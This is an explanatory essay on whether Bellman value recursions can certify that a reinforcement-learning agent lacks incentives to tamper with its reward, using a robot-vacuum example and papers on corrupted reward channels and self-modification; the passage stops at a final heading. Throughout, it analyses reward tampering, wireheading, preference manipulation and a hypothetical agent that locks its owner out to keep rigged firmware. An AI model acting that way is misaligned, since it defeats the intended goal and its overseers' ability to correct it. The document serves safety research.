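# Can Bellman-style value analysis certify that a learned agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward?

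## Value recursions, reward channels and what a certificate must show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training pushes the agent towards actions that bring more reward over time. Much of the theory rests on Bellman equations, which define the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the value of the next situation, discounted slightly for the delay. To write such an equation, one must first specify the reward function. In a working machine, the reward comes from sensors, software and sometimes human ratings, and an agent that acts in the same world may be able to interfere with them. Researchers call this reward tampering. Whether value analysis can certify that an agent has no incentive to tamper depends first on what goes into the equations.

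### The recursion

A robot vacuum cleaner looks after one room. The standard model for its situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines using the following parts. The states $s$ are the room being clean or dirty, and the actions $a$ are sweeping or staying docked. The transition probability $P(s,a,s')$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ one step later, and it depends on nothing earlier than the current state and action. Suppose that sweeping a dirty room gets it clean half the time, sweeping a clean room keeps it clean, and a step spent docked always ends with a dirty room. The reward $r(s,a,s')$ is 1 if the step ends with a clean room and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.9, makes a reward that arrives one step later count for nine tenths as much. A policy $\pi$ is the robot's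 rule for choosing actions, with $\pi(s,a)$ the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$.

The value of a state under a fixed policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on, and it satisfies

$$v^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\bigl(r(s,a,s')+\gamma\, v^{\pi}(s')\bigr).$$

The recursion adds the reward for this step to the discounted value of the next state, averages that sum over where the action may lead, then averages over the actions the policy may pick. For a policy that always sweeps, a clean room has value $v=1+0.9v$, which gives 10. A dirty room has value $v=0.5(1+0.9\times 10)+0.5\times 0.9v$, which gives about 9.09.

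For the best possible policy, a maximum replaces the average over actions:

$$v^{*}(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\bigl(r(s,a,s')+\gamma\, v^{*}(s')\bigr).$$

The sum inside the maximum is the action's Q-value, $Q^{*}(s,a)$, which is the expected discounted reward from taking $a$ in state $s$ and following the best policy afterwards. Any other policy $\pi$ has its own Q-values, with $v^{\pi}$ in place of $v^{*}$. In the dirty room, sweeping has a Q-value of 9.09 and docking has a Q-value of $0.9\times 9.09$, or 8.18, so the robot should sweep.

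Although $v^{*}$ appears on both sides, the equation determines it uniquely when $\gamma$ is below one. If $d$ is the largest difference between two guesses at the values, over all states, then substituting each guess into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most $\gamma d$. This is because, for any single action, the reward terms cancel and leave $\gamma$ times an average of the differences, and choosing the best action cannot widen the gap. If both guesses were solutions, substitution would leave them unchanged, so $d\le\gamma d$, which is possible with $\gamma<1$ only if $d=0$. *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtains the optimal values by repeated substitution, which converges from any starting guess because each round shrinks the error in the same way. A guess for the robot that is wrong by 10 is wrong by at most about 0.05 after fifty rounds.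 With $\gamma=1$ the argument fails, and the robot's equation becomes $v=1+v$, which has no solution.

Grand-Clément also proves that a policy which takes a maximising action in every state does at least as well from every starting state as any other policy, even one that uses the robot's whole history.

All of this depends on the fixed-reward assumption: the reward function $r$ does not change over time. Because $r$ has no time index, the recursion expands to $r(s_0,a_0,s_1)+\gamma r(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2,s_3)+\cdots$, and the same function scores the first step and the thousandth, whatever the agent did in between. The uniqueness proof does not test this assumption, because the rewards cancel and the proof holds for any bounded $r$, including one the designer would reject.

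In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) give a simple hypothetical example in which the assumption fails. They write the recursion for whole histories, with a single utility function in place of $r$, and restrict it to agents that cannot modify themselves. They then imagine a chess program that types its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that resets the program's utility function to the constant 1. After that command, the program has a perfect score whatever it does, so it has no reason to keep playing chess.

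### The reward channel

A robot receives its reward through sensors and software, not by reading $r$ directly from the state of the world. In a cleaning robot, a dust sensor produces a reading, the firmware converts it to a number, and the learning algorithm receives that number. The reward channel is the whole physical and computational process that turns events into the reward the agent receives, which is called the observed reward. The intended reward is what the designer meant to reward, in this case a clean room.

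*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) relates the observed reward $\hat R$ to the true reward $\dot R$ by $\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s))$, where $C_s$ is a corruption function that may differ from state to state. In most states $C_s$ changes nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reward, so in the shower $C_s$ maps every true reward to 1.

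A textbook MDP has no $C_s$, so the observed reward always matches the true one. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this the secure feedback assumption in *REALab*. It can fail even when the fixed-reward assumption holds, because a strip of tape over the robot's sensor can make the observed reward differ from the intended one while the firmware routine never changes. Reward channels can also include people. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. If it gets the user hooked on addictive games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up.

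The standard division of tampering comes from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, and *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) still uses it. Reward-function tampering is an inappropriate change to the function that computes reward, or to the feedback that trains it. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets certain sequences of moves run arbitrary code, and a capable agent could use it to write its own score. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might forge one. Reward-input tampering is an inappropriate change to the information that the reward function reads. For example, a self-driving car could exploit a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at the destination, which gives an unchanged reward function a false position.

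The word "inappropriate" matters in both definitions. An owner who installs new firmware changes the reward function, and a robot that turns its camera changes the function's input, but neither is tampering. For Everitt and colleagues, whether a change to the function is inappropriate depends on conditions the user assumes will hold, such as the agent leaving the source code alone. Whether a change to the input is inappropriate depends on an intended range of variation in how readings relate to the world. Somebody has to state these conditions, because they cannot be derived from a list of states and probabilities.

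Tampering also differs from exploiting a badly written reward function. In the best-known case, an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. The score counter worked as programmed, but the programmers had rewarded the wrong thing. Similarly, if a designer rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for each gram of dust it collects, the robot might tip out its bin and sweep up the same dust again. The distinction is less clear for reward inputs, because Everitt and colleagues class reward-input tampering as a variety of gaming in which the agent exploits the reward function by feeding it false inputs. A workable test is whether the agent changed the relation between events and readings. The robot in the shower did, but the robot that tips out its dust did not, so a proof about tampering does not cover the second case.

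### Incentive, optimum and behaviour

An agent has a tampering incentive when it can cause the tampering and the tampering raises the quantity it optimises. Everitt and colleagues give this test for instrumental goals in general, with observed reward as the quantity. The definition here also covers agents that optimise something else.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner maximises observed reward and can tape over its sensor, which then reports a clean room from that step on. In a dirty room, taping yields $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$, against 9.09 for honest sweeping, so both conditions hold. In a clean room, sweeping already yields 10, so taping adds nothing and the second condition fails. Likewise, an agent whose reward function gives the maximum in every state has no incentive to tamper in any of them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a more drastic version in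 terms of optimal Q-values. An action named REWIRE fixes all later rewards at a level above anything legitimate work can yield, so it beats every course of action without tampering. That result depends almost entirely on the assumed reward level, whereas taping is better than sweeping in a dirty room even though it yields no more reward than an honestly clean room does.

Three claims about such a robot are easy to confuse: that tampering is not optimal, that the robot has no incentive to tamper, and that it will not tamper.

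Optimality ranks whole courses of action under a stated objective, including the steps needed to carry them out, so an agent can have an incentive to tamper even when tampering is not optimal. Suppose that the robot must first spend one unrewarded step fetching the tape. Taping is then worth $0.9\times 10=9.0$, which is 0.09 less than sweeping, so tampering is no longer optimal. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an instrumental control incentive over a variable as follows: expected utility would change if only that variable took the value it would have had under a different decision, with everything else left as it is under the optimal policy. A robot that kept sweeping and had its sensor covered from the second step, without spending any steps on it, would expect $0.5+9.0=9.5$ instead of 9.09, so the incentive remains. If the tape were within reach, taping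 would be optimal again, which is a good reason to be wary of a safety argument that relies on tampering taking too much effort.

An agent can have no incentive to tamper and still tamper under some optimal policies. In the clean room, with the tape at hand, the robot has no incentive to use it, but taping has the same value as sweeping, so some optimal policies tape. In their work on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues object to an earlier theorem for this reason. Bill Hibbard had proved that some optimal policy does not modify itself. They wanted the result for all optimal policies, because a designer needs to know that things cannot go wrong, and one harmless optimal policy does not show that.

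The claim that a robot will not tamper is a prediction about one machine. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, point out that tampering depends on capability as well as incentive. A vacuum cleaner that has never learned what tape does will leave its sensor alone, but its good record provides very little evidence about how a more capable successor trained on the same reward would behave. A robot with no incentive to tamper may still interfere with its sensor. It may knock the sensor loose while sweeping, a side effect that the definition in *Agent Incentives* deliberately excludes, or it may try the tape at random while it is still learning. It may also act for reasons that the analysis never modelled. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy, from control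 incentives, which concern what an optimal policy would gain.

### The links of a certificate

From here on, a certificate means an argument that a given agent, under stated assumptions, has no incentive to tamper with its reward. This is the middle one of those claims. Applying the argument to an agent that has actually been trained requires four links between the two.

- A correct model. It has to include the sensor, the firmware and whatever the robot can do to either, because a model without tape in it assigns no value to taping.
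- A stated objective. "The robot maximises reward" is too vague once the reward function can change: the robot might be maximising whatever number the channel delivers later, or scoring every future with the function now in its firmware. A forged firmware update that pays 1 at every step, dirty room or not, can raise the first quantity but does nothing for the second. Tape over the sensor can raise both, because the function now in the firmware would score the false readings as a clean room too.
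- A proof about that objective. This is the job of the value recursion, and the proof should cover every optimal policy, ties included. If training only gets near the optimum, it should say something about near-optimal policies too.
- Evidence that the trained policy pursues the objective. Bellman's equation describes the best policy for a given $r$, and a neural network that came out of training need not be that policy or even aim at $r$, a point on which researchers disagree.

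Everitt and colleagues explicitly limit their analysis of reward tampering to outer alignment, the question of whether the training objective is the right one. They leave aside whether the trained system adopts that objective. For the vacuum cleaner, this second question calls for experiments that place the trained robot in a dirty room with the tape in reach, and then in rooms unlike any it trained in.

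## Putting the reward channel inside the model

A certificate requires a model that includes the reward channel, but a channel that can change seems to violate the fixed-reward assumption. The standard solution is to include the channel's condition in the state. Here $\theta$ is that condition, such as which reward routine the firmware holds or whether tape covers the sensor, and $s$ still describes the room. The enlarged state is the pair $(s,\theta)$, and the reward $R(s;\theta)$ is the number that a channel in condition $\theta$ delivers when the room is in state $s$.

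Everitt and colleagues use this construction in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Alongside the usual transition probabilities, their model has a law for how $\theta$ moves from one step to the next. It depends on the present $\theta$, the state, the action and the reward function the user intended, so it covers the owner's updates as well as the agent's interference. If the reward may also depend on the action, the recursion becomes

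$$v^{*}(s,\theta)=\max_{a}\Bigl(R(s,a;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s',\theta'}P(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)\,v^{*}(s',\theta')\Bigr).$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with $\theta$ included in the state. $R$ is now a single fixed function, and a change in $\theta$ is an ordinary transition, like the room getting dirty. The earlier results on uniqueness and optimality still hold. Even the chess program that can reset its own utility function fits this model, with $\theta$ recording which utility function it runs. The fixed-reward assumption hides tampering only when the model omits $\theta$.

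The agent does not have to observe $\theta$. If a robot may be unsure whether its firmware is still the original, the model's state becomes the robot's belief, a probability distribution over the possible conditions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses this kind of model for its REWIRE proof, which relies on the fact that every finite decision process with hidden states can be recast as a fully observable one whose states are beliefs. The new process has a continuum of states and is much harder to solve, but the recursion has the same form.

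### A robot that can rewrite its firmware

For example, suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works in a room with an open window. Dust keeps blowing in, so a step of sweeping leaves 60% of the floor clean, and the robot receives a reward of 0.6. The robot can instead spend a step rewriting its reward routine. It sweeps nothing and receives 0 for that step, but then receives 1 on every later step, however dirty the floor is. The discount factor is 0.9.

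The room's state plays no role here, so only $\theta$ matters, and it is either intact or rigged. A rigged channel gives a reward of 1 per step forever, for a discounted value of 10. Tampering is therefore worth $0+0.9\times 10=9$, while working forever is worth $0.6/(1-0.9)=6$, a difference of 3. The Q-values of tampering and working differ by only 0.3, because the Q-value of working is the value of working for one step and then tampering, which is $0.6+0.9\times 9=8.7$.

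For a general discount factor, sweeping forever is worth $0.6/(1-\gamma)$ and tampering is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so tampering has the higher value whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 0.6. At $\gamma=0.5$ the robot sweeps, because the reward it would give up in the first step is larger than the discounted gain that would follow.

Now suppose an analyst leaves $\theta$ out. The model then has a single state, to which both actions return. Working earns a reward of 0.6, and tampering looks like an idle step that earns 0. The value of the state is 6 and tampering is worth $0.9\times 6=5.4$, so the analyst certifies the robot. Changing the discount factor would not alter this result, because both actions lead to the same future in this model and tampering is therefore worth exactly 0.6 less at every $\gamma$. The calculation is correct, but it applies to a robot that cannot tamper.

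Data may not reveal the omission either. The small model fits the robot's log perfectly if the robot has never rigged its channel. Once the robot has rigged it, the log contains rewards of 0.6 for sweeping and later rewards of 1 for the same action in the same state of the small model, and no single function of state and action fits both.

Suppose a tampering attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise changes nothing. The robot gives up the 0.6 reward it would have got by sweeping for that step. Success adds 0.4 to the reward at every later step, which has a discounted value of $0.9\times 0.4/0.1=3.6$. Trying is therefore better than sweeping when $3.6p>0.6$, or $p>1/6$. The threshold is the same if the robot can try again after a failure, because at $p=1/6$ trying until it works is worth exactly 6, the same as sweeping forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold drops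 to 1/66, or about 1.5%. An argument that tampering would usually fail is thus fairly weak support for a certificate, especially for an agent that plans far ahead.

Whether tampering is worthwhile also depends on how long the damage lasts. In REALab, the simulation platform of Kumar and colleagues, the distance between two blocks on the floor, a base block and an offset block, encodes the reward. Each new reward resets the offset block's position relative to where the base block originally stood. Pushing the offset block therefore corrupts only the next reading, while moving the base block corrupts every reading from then on. In the vacuum cleaner's case, a rigged channel that recovers after one step adds 0.36, less than the 0.6 lost by tampering. One that lasts two steps adds $0.36+0.324=0.684$, so tampering is again worthwhile. These totals apply if the robot cannot renew the damage while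 it lasts. If it can, a one-step corruption is worth as much as a permanent one, because the channel also gives a reward of 1 during the renewal.

When people supply the reward, $\theta$ becomes very large. Kumar and colleagues model a personal assistant that learns from its user's feedback. They point out that the state has to include the user's mental state and sources of information, since these determine how far the reported preferences depart from the ones the user would have had without manipulation. Nobody can write down such a state in full, so an analyst has to choose what to include and may leave out a route to the reward, as the one-state model left out the firmware.

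### What the equations do not label

The enlarged model gives the right values, but none of its symbols marks an action as tampering. Everitt and colleagues state that reward-function tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP". Someone has to specify which part of the environment is the reward function and which conditions make changing it inappropriate. Their model represents those conditions as a set of state-action pairs. The recursion does not use that set, so deleting it would leave every value unchanged.

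The vacuum cleaner's equations show why. The two conditions, the two actions and all the numbers can stay the same while $\theta$ records whether the window is open. The robot can spend a step closing it. It receives 0 for that step because it sweeps nothing, but no more dust comes in, so the floor stays clean whatever the robot does and the reward is 1 a step from then on. Closing the window is worth 9 and sweeping forever is worth 6, as before, and the owner would be delighted to have the robot close the window.

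Even if we know that $\theta$ is the firmware, we can't tell whether changing it is tampering, because the same numbers also fit an official update. For example, an owner who is closing the room for the winter may want the robot to dock for a step and install a routine that gives full reward for standing idle.

Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, makes the same point about wireheading, an older term for an agent seizing control of its own reward. In his example, an AI that is rewarded only when a human presses a button tricks the human into pressing it. If the human is a tester whose approval was meant to show that the AI behaves well, this is wireheading. If the human is a meddlesome inspector whom the developers want gone, and pressing the button gets rid of him or her, the same software has done what they wanted. A commenter proposed a structural test instead,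 under which an agent wireheads if it sets its reward function to the maximum, so that nothing in the outside world affects its reward any more. Armstrong replied that the test works only if maximal reward is not what people actually want. The closed-window example supports him, because there too the reward stays at its maximum whatever the robot does next.

The label is no easier to find when the agent tampers with the input. Everitt and colleagues observe that a camera's picture is usually related to the full state of the world only in that it shows whatever is in front of the camera. An agent that holds up a photograph of a clean room does not change that relation. The photograph counts as changing how readings relate to the world only once somebody has picked out the features that matter for the task, such as the dust on the floor.

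When the reward depends on human preferences, people may agree on the model but disagree about whether an influence counts as tampering. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines dynamic-reward MDPs, in which $\theta$ is a person's cognitive state (preferences, beliefs, moods) and a family of functions $R_\theta$ gives that person's evaluation of each step. In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If the system scores every step by Bob's rating at the time, then over any horizon longer than two steps the optimal policy always exposes him. Most people would call that manipulation. But if the conspiracy theories were replaced with an exercise programme that Bob hates at first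 and later values, the same numbers would describe something that many people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may not identify the correct notion of optimality.

They also consider the suggestion that putting $\theta$ in the state resolves the difficulty. If this means scoring each step by the reward function in force at that step, it is already a choice of objective, and the same one that made the system convert Bob. Otherwise, the objective still has to be chosen. The recursion above scores each step by the reward function then in force, which is correct for an agent that maximises the number its channel delivers. Other recursions score the whole future by today's reward function and can give a different answer.

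A second reward function can partly replace the label. Kumar and colleagues note that rewards have two uses in an ordinary MDP: designers use them to evaluate a policy, and agents learn from them. Separating these uses allows a test based only on outcomes. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies this test to changes of policy. A change is reward hacking if it raises the expected return under the observed reward and lowers it under the intended one. When the vacuum cleaner switches from sweeping to rigging its firmware, its observed return rises from 6 to 9. Its intended return falls from 6 to 0 if it then stands idle, or to 5.4 if it goes back to sweeping. The recursion cannot predict which it will do, because a rigged channel gives a reward of 1 either way. When the vacuum cleaner closes the window, both returns rise to 9.

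The test separates these two cases without a list of forbidden actions. It also flags a robot that dumps out its dust and sweeps it up again, which is not tampering, so the test measures harm but not whether tampering caused it. The test also requires the intended reward, which the agent never observes.

### Corrupt-reward decision processes

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt and colleagues, analyzes what an agent can achieve if it sees only the observed reward. It defines a corrupt-reward MDP as a tuple $\langle \mathcal S,\mathcal A,\mathcal R,T,\dot R,C\rangle$, where $\mathcal S$, $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal R$ are finite sets of states, actions and rewards, the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $T$ is the transition function. The true reward function $\dot R$ and the corruption function $C$ together determine the observed reward $\hat R$. An ordinary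 value recursion can run on $\hat R$, but the designer cares about $\dot R$.

The agent knows that the process it is in belongs to some class, but not which process it is. Its regret is how much less true reward it collects over $t$ steps than a policy chosen with knowledge of the process. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all processes in the class.

Their first theorem is a no-free-lunch result. If the class allows every true reward function and every corruption function, then no policy can have a worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each process with a mirror image, in which the true reward of every state is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption function is $C_s(1-x)$ instead of $C_s(x)$. The two changes cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards and behaves identically in both processes. Its true returns in the two add up to $t$. Let $M$ and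 $m$ be the highest and lowest true returns any policy can get in the first process, and let $G$ be this agent's true return there. Its regret is $M-G$ in the first process and $G-m$ in the mirror image. These regrets add up to $M-m$, so one of them is at least half of that. Choosing the process with the largest $M-m$ gives the theorem.

In the vacuum cleaner example, the labelling problem becomes a learning problem. The robot observes a reward of 0.6 for sweeping and 1 once $\theta$ has changed. In one process, the 1 is false and the true reward is 0. In the mirror image, the 1 is correct but the 0.6 is false, and the true reward for sweeping is 0.4. The robot cannot learn which process it is in from more experience, because both always produce the same observations.

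The theorem allows any corruption, so an obvious response is to limit it. Everitt and colleagues assume that a known set of states is safe and that at most $q$ of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They reject the seemingly milder assumption that observed and true rewards are always close, because it fails in all their examples, where corrupt states have high observed rewards but little or no true reward. They make the task easier still by assuming that the agent can travel between any two states and stay in any state, and that high true rewards are plentiful.

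Even so, two natural agents fail. One maximises expected observed reward. The other treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward, given its beliefs about which states might be corrupt. In some classes of processes, each agent's average regret per step approaches $1-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of risky states. With 25 risky states, that is 0.96 out of a maximum of 1.

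The second agent's failure is more surprising. Under almost any prior belief, it prefers one state after exploring. The class contains another process with the same observations, in which the preferred state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward, while a different state has true reward 1. The agent cannot tell the two processes apart, so it settles in its preferred state in both. Designing an agent to pursue the intended reward is therefore not enough if it can learn only from the observed reward.

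### Second opinions and weaker optimisation

The problem arises because an ordinary agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the shower short-circuits the sensor, every reading about the shower comes from that broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state receives information about the reward of another state.

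The smallest example has two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. An ordinary agent sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Either reading could be false, but not both, so the true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), but not (1, 0). In each state, an agent with decoupled feedback gets a reading for both states. If it sees (0, 1) both times, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other pair would require both states to be corrupt.

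The general theorem requires that the agent can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case, at most $q$ of the readings are false, so a majority vote is always right. Some policy then learns the true reward function in finite expected time, and the average regret of the agent that maximises expected true reward goes to zero. The learning time can still be very long. The paper's bound is $4D|\mathcal A|^{2D}|\mathcal S|^3$ steps, where $D$ is the longest expected travel time between two states under the best route, so the bound grows exponentially with $D$.

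Whether a real training scheme meets the condition depends on where its information comes from. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets it only if there is no corruption. An agent that learns values from stories can meet it because it can hear about the shower in many places. An agent that receives occasional careful evaluations can also meet it, because it can get them in the laboratory, which the designers have made safe. Inferring the reward from watching a human act is a borderline case, because the human's choices mostly give information about nearby states. Everitt and colleagues construct a two-state example in which all the evidence for the favoured state comes from that state itself, and the agent stays there at maximum regret.

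The guarantee covers faults that depend on where the agent is when it receives the information, but not a supervisor who holds the same mistaken view everywhere, because consistent corruption across all states looks the same as no corruption. Kumar and colleagues later extended the model to corrupt feedback MDPs, in which the agent sends a query with each action, possibly about an action it has not taken, and the answer passes through a corruption function before reaching the agent.

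When there is no other source of information to check the observed reward against, an agent can instead optimise less hard. A quantilising agent explores until it has seen every state, then picks at random among those whose observed reward is at least some threshold $\delta$, and stays there. At most $q$ of these candidates are corrupt, so the agent is unlikely to pick a corrupt one if there are many candidates. Under the same favourable assumptions that were not enough for the other two agents, the best threshold keeps average regret to at most $1-\bigl(1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}\bigr)^2$. This bound is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt.

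Everitt and colleagues tried this on a grid of 25 tiles, with 100 runs of a million steps for each agent. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, the goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. With four goal tiles, a standard value-learning agent averaged 0.92 in observed reward but 0.009 in true reward, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The best quantilising agent averaged 0.92 in observed reward and 0.77 in true reward. With only one goal tile, the best quantilising agent reached a true reward of 0.38, and its runs varied widely. Good tiles were scarce in both grids, which violates the theorem's assumption of plentiful reward, so its bound was not guaranteed to hold. A quantilising agent is also designed not to maximise, so an argument about optimal policies does not apply to it.

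None of these guarantees applies to the robot with the rigged firmware. Everitt and colleagues assumed that a state is always corrupt in the same way, and they left open what happens when the agent's own actions change the corruption function. Putting $\theta$ into the state turns a changeable corruption function into a fixed one, but the decoupled-feedback theorem and the quantilisation bound both assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. A robot that has permanently rigged its channel cannot get back to an intact one. Their more general quantilisation result does not need that assumption, but it requires each fixed policy's long-run behaviour not to depend on where it started. A robot that always sweeps violates this requirement because its channel stays intact or rigged, depending on how it began. An owner who regularly reinstalls the original firmware could make it possible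 to return to an intact channel, if the robot cannot prevent the reinstallation.

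## Choosing which reward function scores the future

When a robot vacuum cleaner rewrites its reward routine, an analyst can score what happens afterwards with either the current routine or the rewritten one. The recursion over the enlarged state uses the rewritten routine. An analyst who uses the current routine instead must also decide whether to account for the fact that the robot may behave differently after the rewrite. These choices can determine whether the same robot in the same room has an incentive to tamper.

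### Three recursions

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt and colleagues define three recursions that make these choices differently. At every step $k$, their agent chooses both a world action and the utility function $u_{k+1}$ that it will use from the next step on. It can leave itself unmodified by choosing the function it already has. In a variant of the model, the agent chooses its next policy $\pi_{k+1}$ directly. The environment then returns a percept $e$, which is everything the agent receives from outside in that step. A utility function maps the history of world actions and percepts to a number between 0 and 1, so it serves as a reward function.

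Let $h$ be the history before step $k$, and let $t$ be the step at which the agent is planning. The hedonistic, ignorant and realistic Q-values of an action $a$ are

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(ha)&=\mathbb{E}_e\bigl[u_{k+1}(hae)+\gamma\,V^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(hae)\bigr]\\
Q_t^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(ha)&=\mathbb{E}_e\bigl[u_{t}(hae)+\gamma\,V_t^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(hae)\bigr]\\
Q_t^{\mathrm{re}}(ha)&=\mathbb{E}_e\bigl[u_{t}(hae)+\gamma\,V_t^{\mathrm{re},\pi_{k+1}}(hae)\bigr]
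\end{aligned}$$

Here $V$ is the Q-value of the action that the policy in its superscript would pick. The policy under evaluation is $\pi$, and $a$ installs $\pi_{k+1}$. If $a$ installs a new utility function, $\pi_{k+1}$ is the optimal policy for that function. Apart from their labels, the three lines differ only in the subscript of $u$, which identifies the utility function that scores the step, and the policy in the superscript of $V$, which chooses the next action.

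The robot gets a reward of 0.6 per step for sweeping, and it can rewrite its routine so that every later step gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, sweeping forever has a value of 6 under all three recursions, because there is then only one reward function and one policy to use.

Under the hedonistic recursion, the new routine scores everything after the rewrite. The enlarged-state recursion gave $0+0.9\times 10=9$, because the old routine still scored the step in which the robot did the rewrite. Everitt and colleagues let the new routine score that step as well, which makes the value 10. Rewriting has a higher value than sweeping in both cases.

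Under the ignorant recursion, the robot scores the future with its current routine and expects to go on sweeping as before. Rewriting the routine therefore appears to waste a step, and is worth $0+0.9\times 6=5.4$. If the robot can rewrite the routine while it sweeps, it loses no time and rewriting ties with honest work at 6. The model that left out the firmware also gave 5.4, but because it couldn't represent the change. An ignorant agent may model its firmware accurately, but its recursion still ignores how the new firmware will change its behaviour.

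Under the realistic recursion, the current reward routine scores the future, but the rewritten robot chooses the actions. The rewritten robot gets a reward of 1 whatever it does, so it has no reason to sweep. If it idles, rewriting is worth 0.6 if the robot sweeps during the rewrite and 0 if it doesn't.

| Recursion | Function that scores a step | Policy that acts next | Rewriting instead of sweeping | Rewriting while sweeping |
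|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | new | either | 9 or 10 | 9.6 or 10 |
| Ignorant | current | present | 5.4 | 6 |
| Realistic | current | successor | 0 | 0.6 |

The last row has a zero only if a robot with the rigged routine idles. Sweeping and idling are equally good for that robot, so it might keep sweeping instead. The realistic values would then be 5.4 and 6, the same as the ignorant ones.

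### The theorems

Everitt and colleagues prove one theorem about each recursion. Theorem 14, on the hedonistic recursion, uses the function $u'$ that returns 1 for every history. Let $\pi'$ be a policy that installs $u'$ at every step and otherwise acts in any way. Then $V^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(h)\le V^{\mathrm{he},\pi'}(h)$ for every policy $\pi$ and every history $h$. The hedonistic recursion expands into a discounted sum in which each step's score comes from the function in force just after it. Under $\pi'$ every score is 1, so the sum is $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$. No utility function can return more than 1, so no policy can do better. Predicting the successor's behaviour would not change this result, because $u'$ returns 1 whatever the successor does.

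The theorem leaves open what a hedonistic agent does after it has rewritten itself. Everitt and colleagues consider it possible that the agent wouldn't care whether anyone shut it down. Their worst case is a survival agent, which cares only about staying in operation to enjoy its false utility and may be hard to stop. The vacuum cleaner with a rigged channel shows how this could happen. Suppose its owner will restore the original firmware after the current step. If the robot allows this, it collects 1 now and then has to rig the channel again, for a total of $1+0.9\times 9=9.1$. If it can lock the owner out, it collects 1 at every step, for a total of 10, because the rigged routine also gives it 1 for the step it spends locking the owner out.

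Under Theorem 15, two policies have equal ignorant values if they act identically in the world and differ only in the self-modification they make after some history. The proof assumes that utilities, beliefs and policies all disregard the record of past modifications. Both policies then lead to the same predicted percepts and later actions, and the same function scores them. An optimal ignorant agent therefore has no incentive to tamper, but it may still do so by chance. When the rewrite carries no penalty, the vacuum cleaner expects 6 from it but may end up with 0.6.

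Theorem 16 is the one that a certificate could use. Suppose that utilities and beliefs disregard the record of modifications, and that the initial policy $\pi_1$ maximises the realistic value according to the initial function $u_1$. Let $\pi_t$ be whatever policy the agent has given itself by step $t$. Then, along the course of action the agent actually takes,

$$Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}(h\,\pi_t(h))=Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}(h\,\pi_1(h)).$$

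In other words, by the original standards every later version of the agent acts as well as the first version would have.

The proof goes one time step at a time. Suppose the present policy acts optimally according to $u_1$, and consider a successor that would act suboptimally after some percept $e'$. Keeping $\pi_1$ does at least as well after every percept and strictly better after $e'$. Because the agent gives every percept a positive probability, installing the successor has a strictly lower expected value, so an optimal policy won't install it. The next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same argument applies to each later step.

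Everitt and colleagues assume that their agents assign every percept a positive probability. Without this assumption, an agent could be certain that its dustbin will never overflow, and it would then expect to lose nothing by installing a program that behaves erratically when the dustbin overflows.

The result allows self-modification as long as the change does no harm as judged by the agent's original utility function. An agent may swap its program for a faster one that behaves the same way, and its utility function need not list permitted changes or penalize others. The agent may even install the constant utility function if it correctly predicts that its successor will keep working. The vacuum cleaner's tie at 6 is such a case, and the outcome there depends on how the successor breaks its own ties.

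The equality also holds only on the path the agent takes. Everitt and colleagues point out that a later policy might act badly after other histories, but they regard this as harmless because those histories shouldn't occur. This is less reassuring for a learning robot that sometimes tries actions at random. It could tape over its sensor by chance, and its installed policy could contain a terrible rule for what to do next.

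### Almost optimal agents

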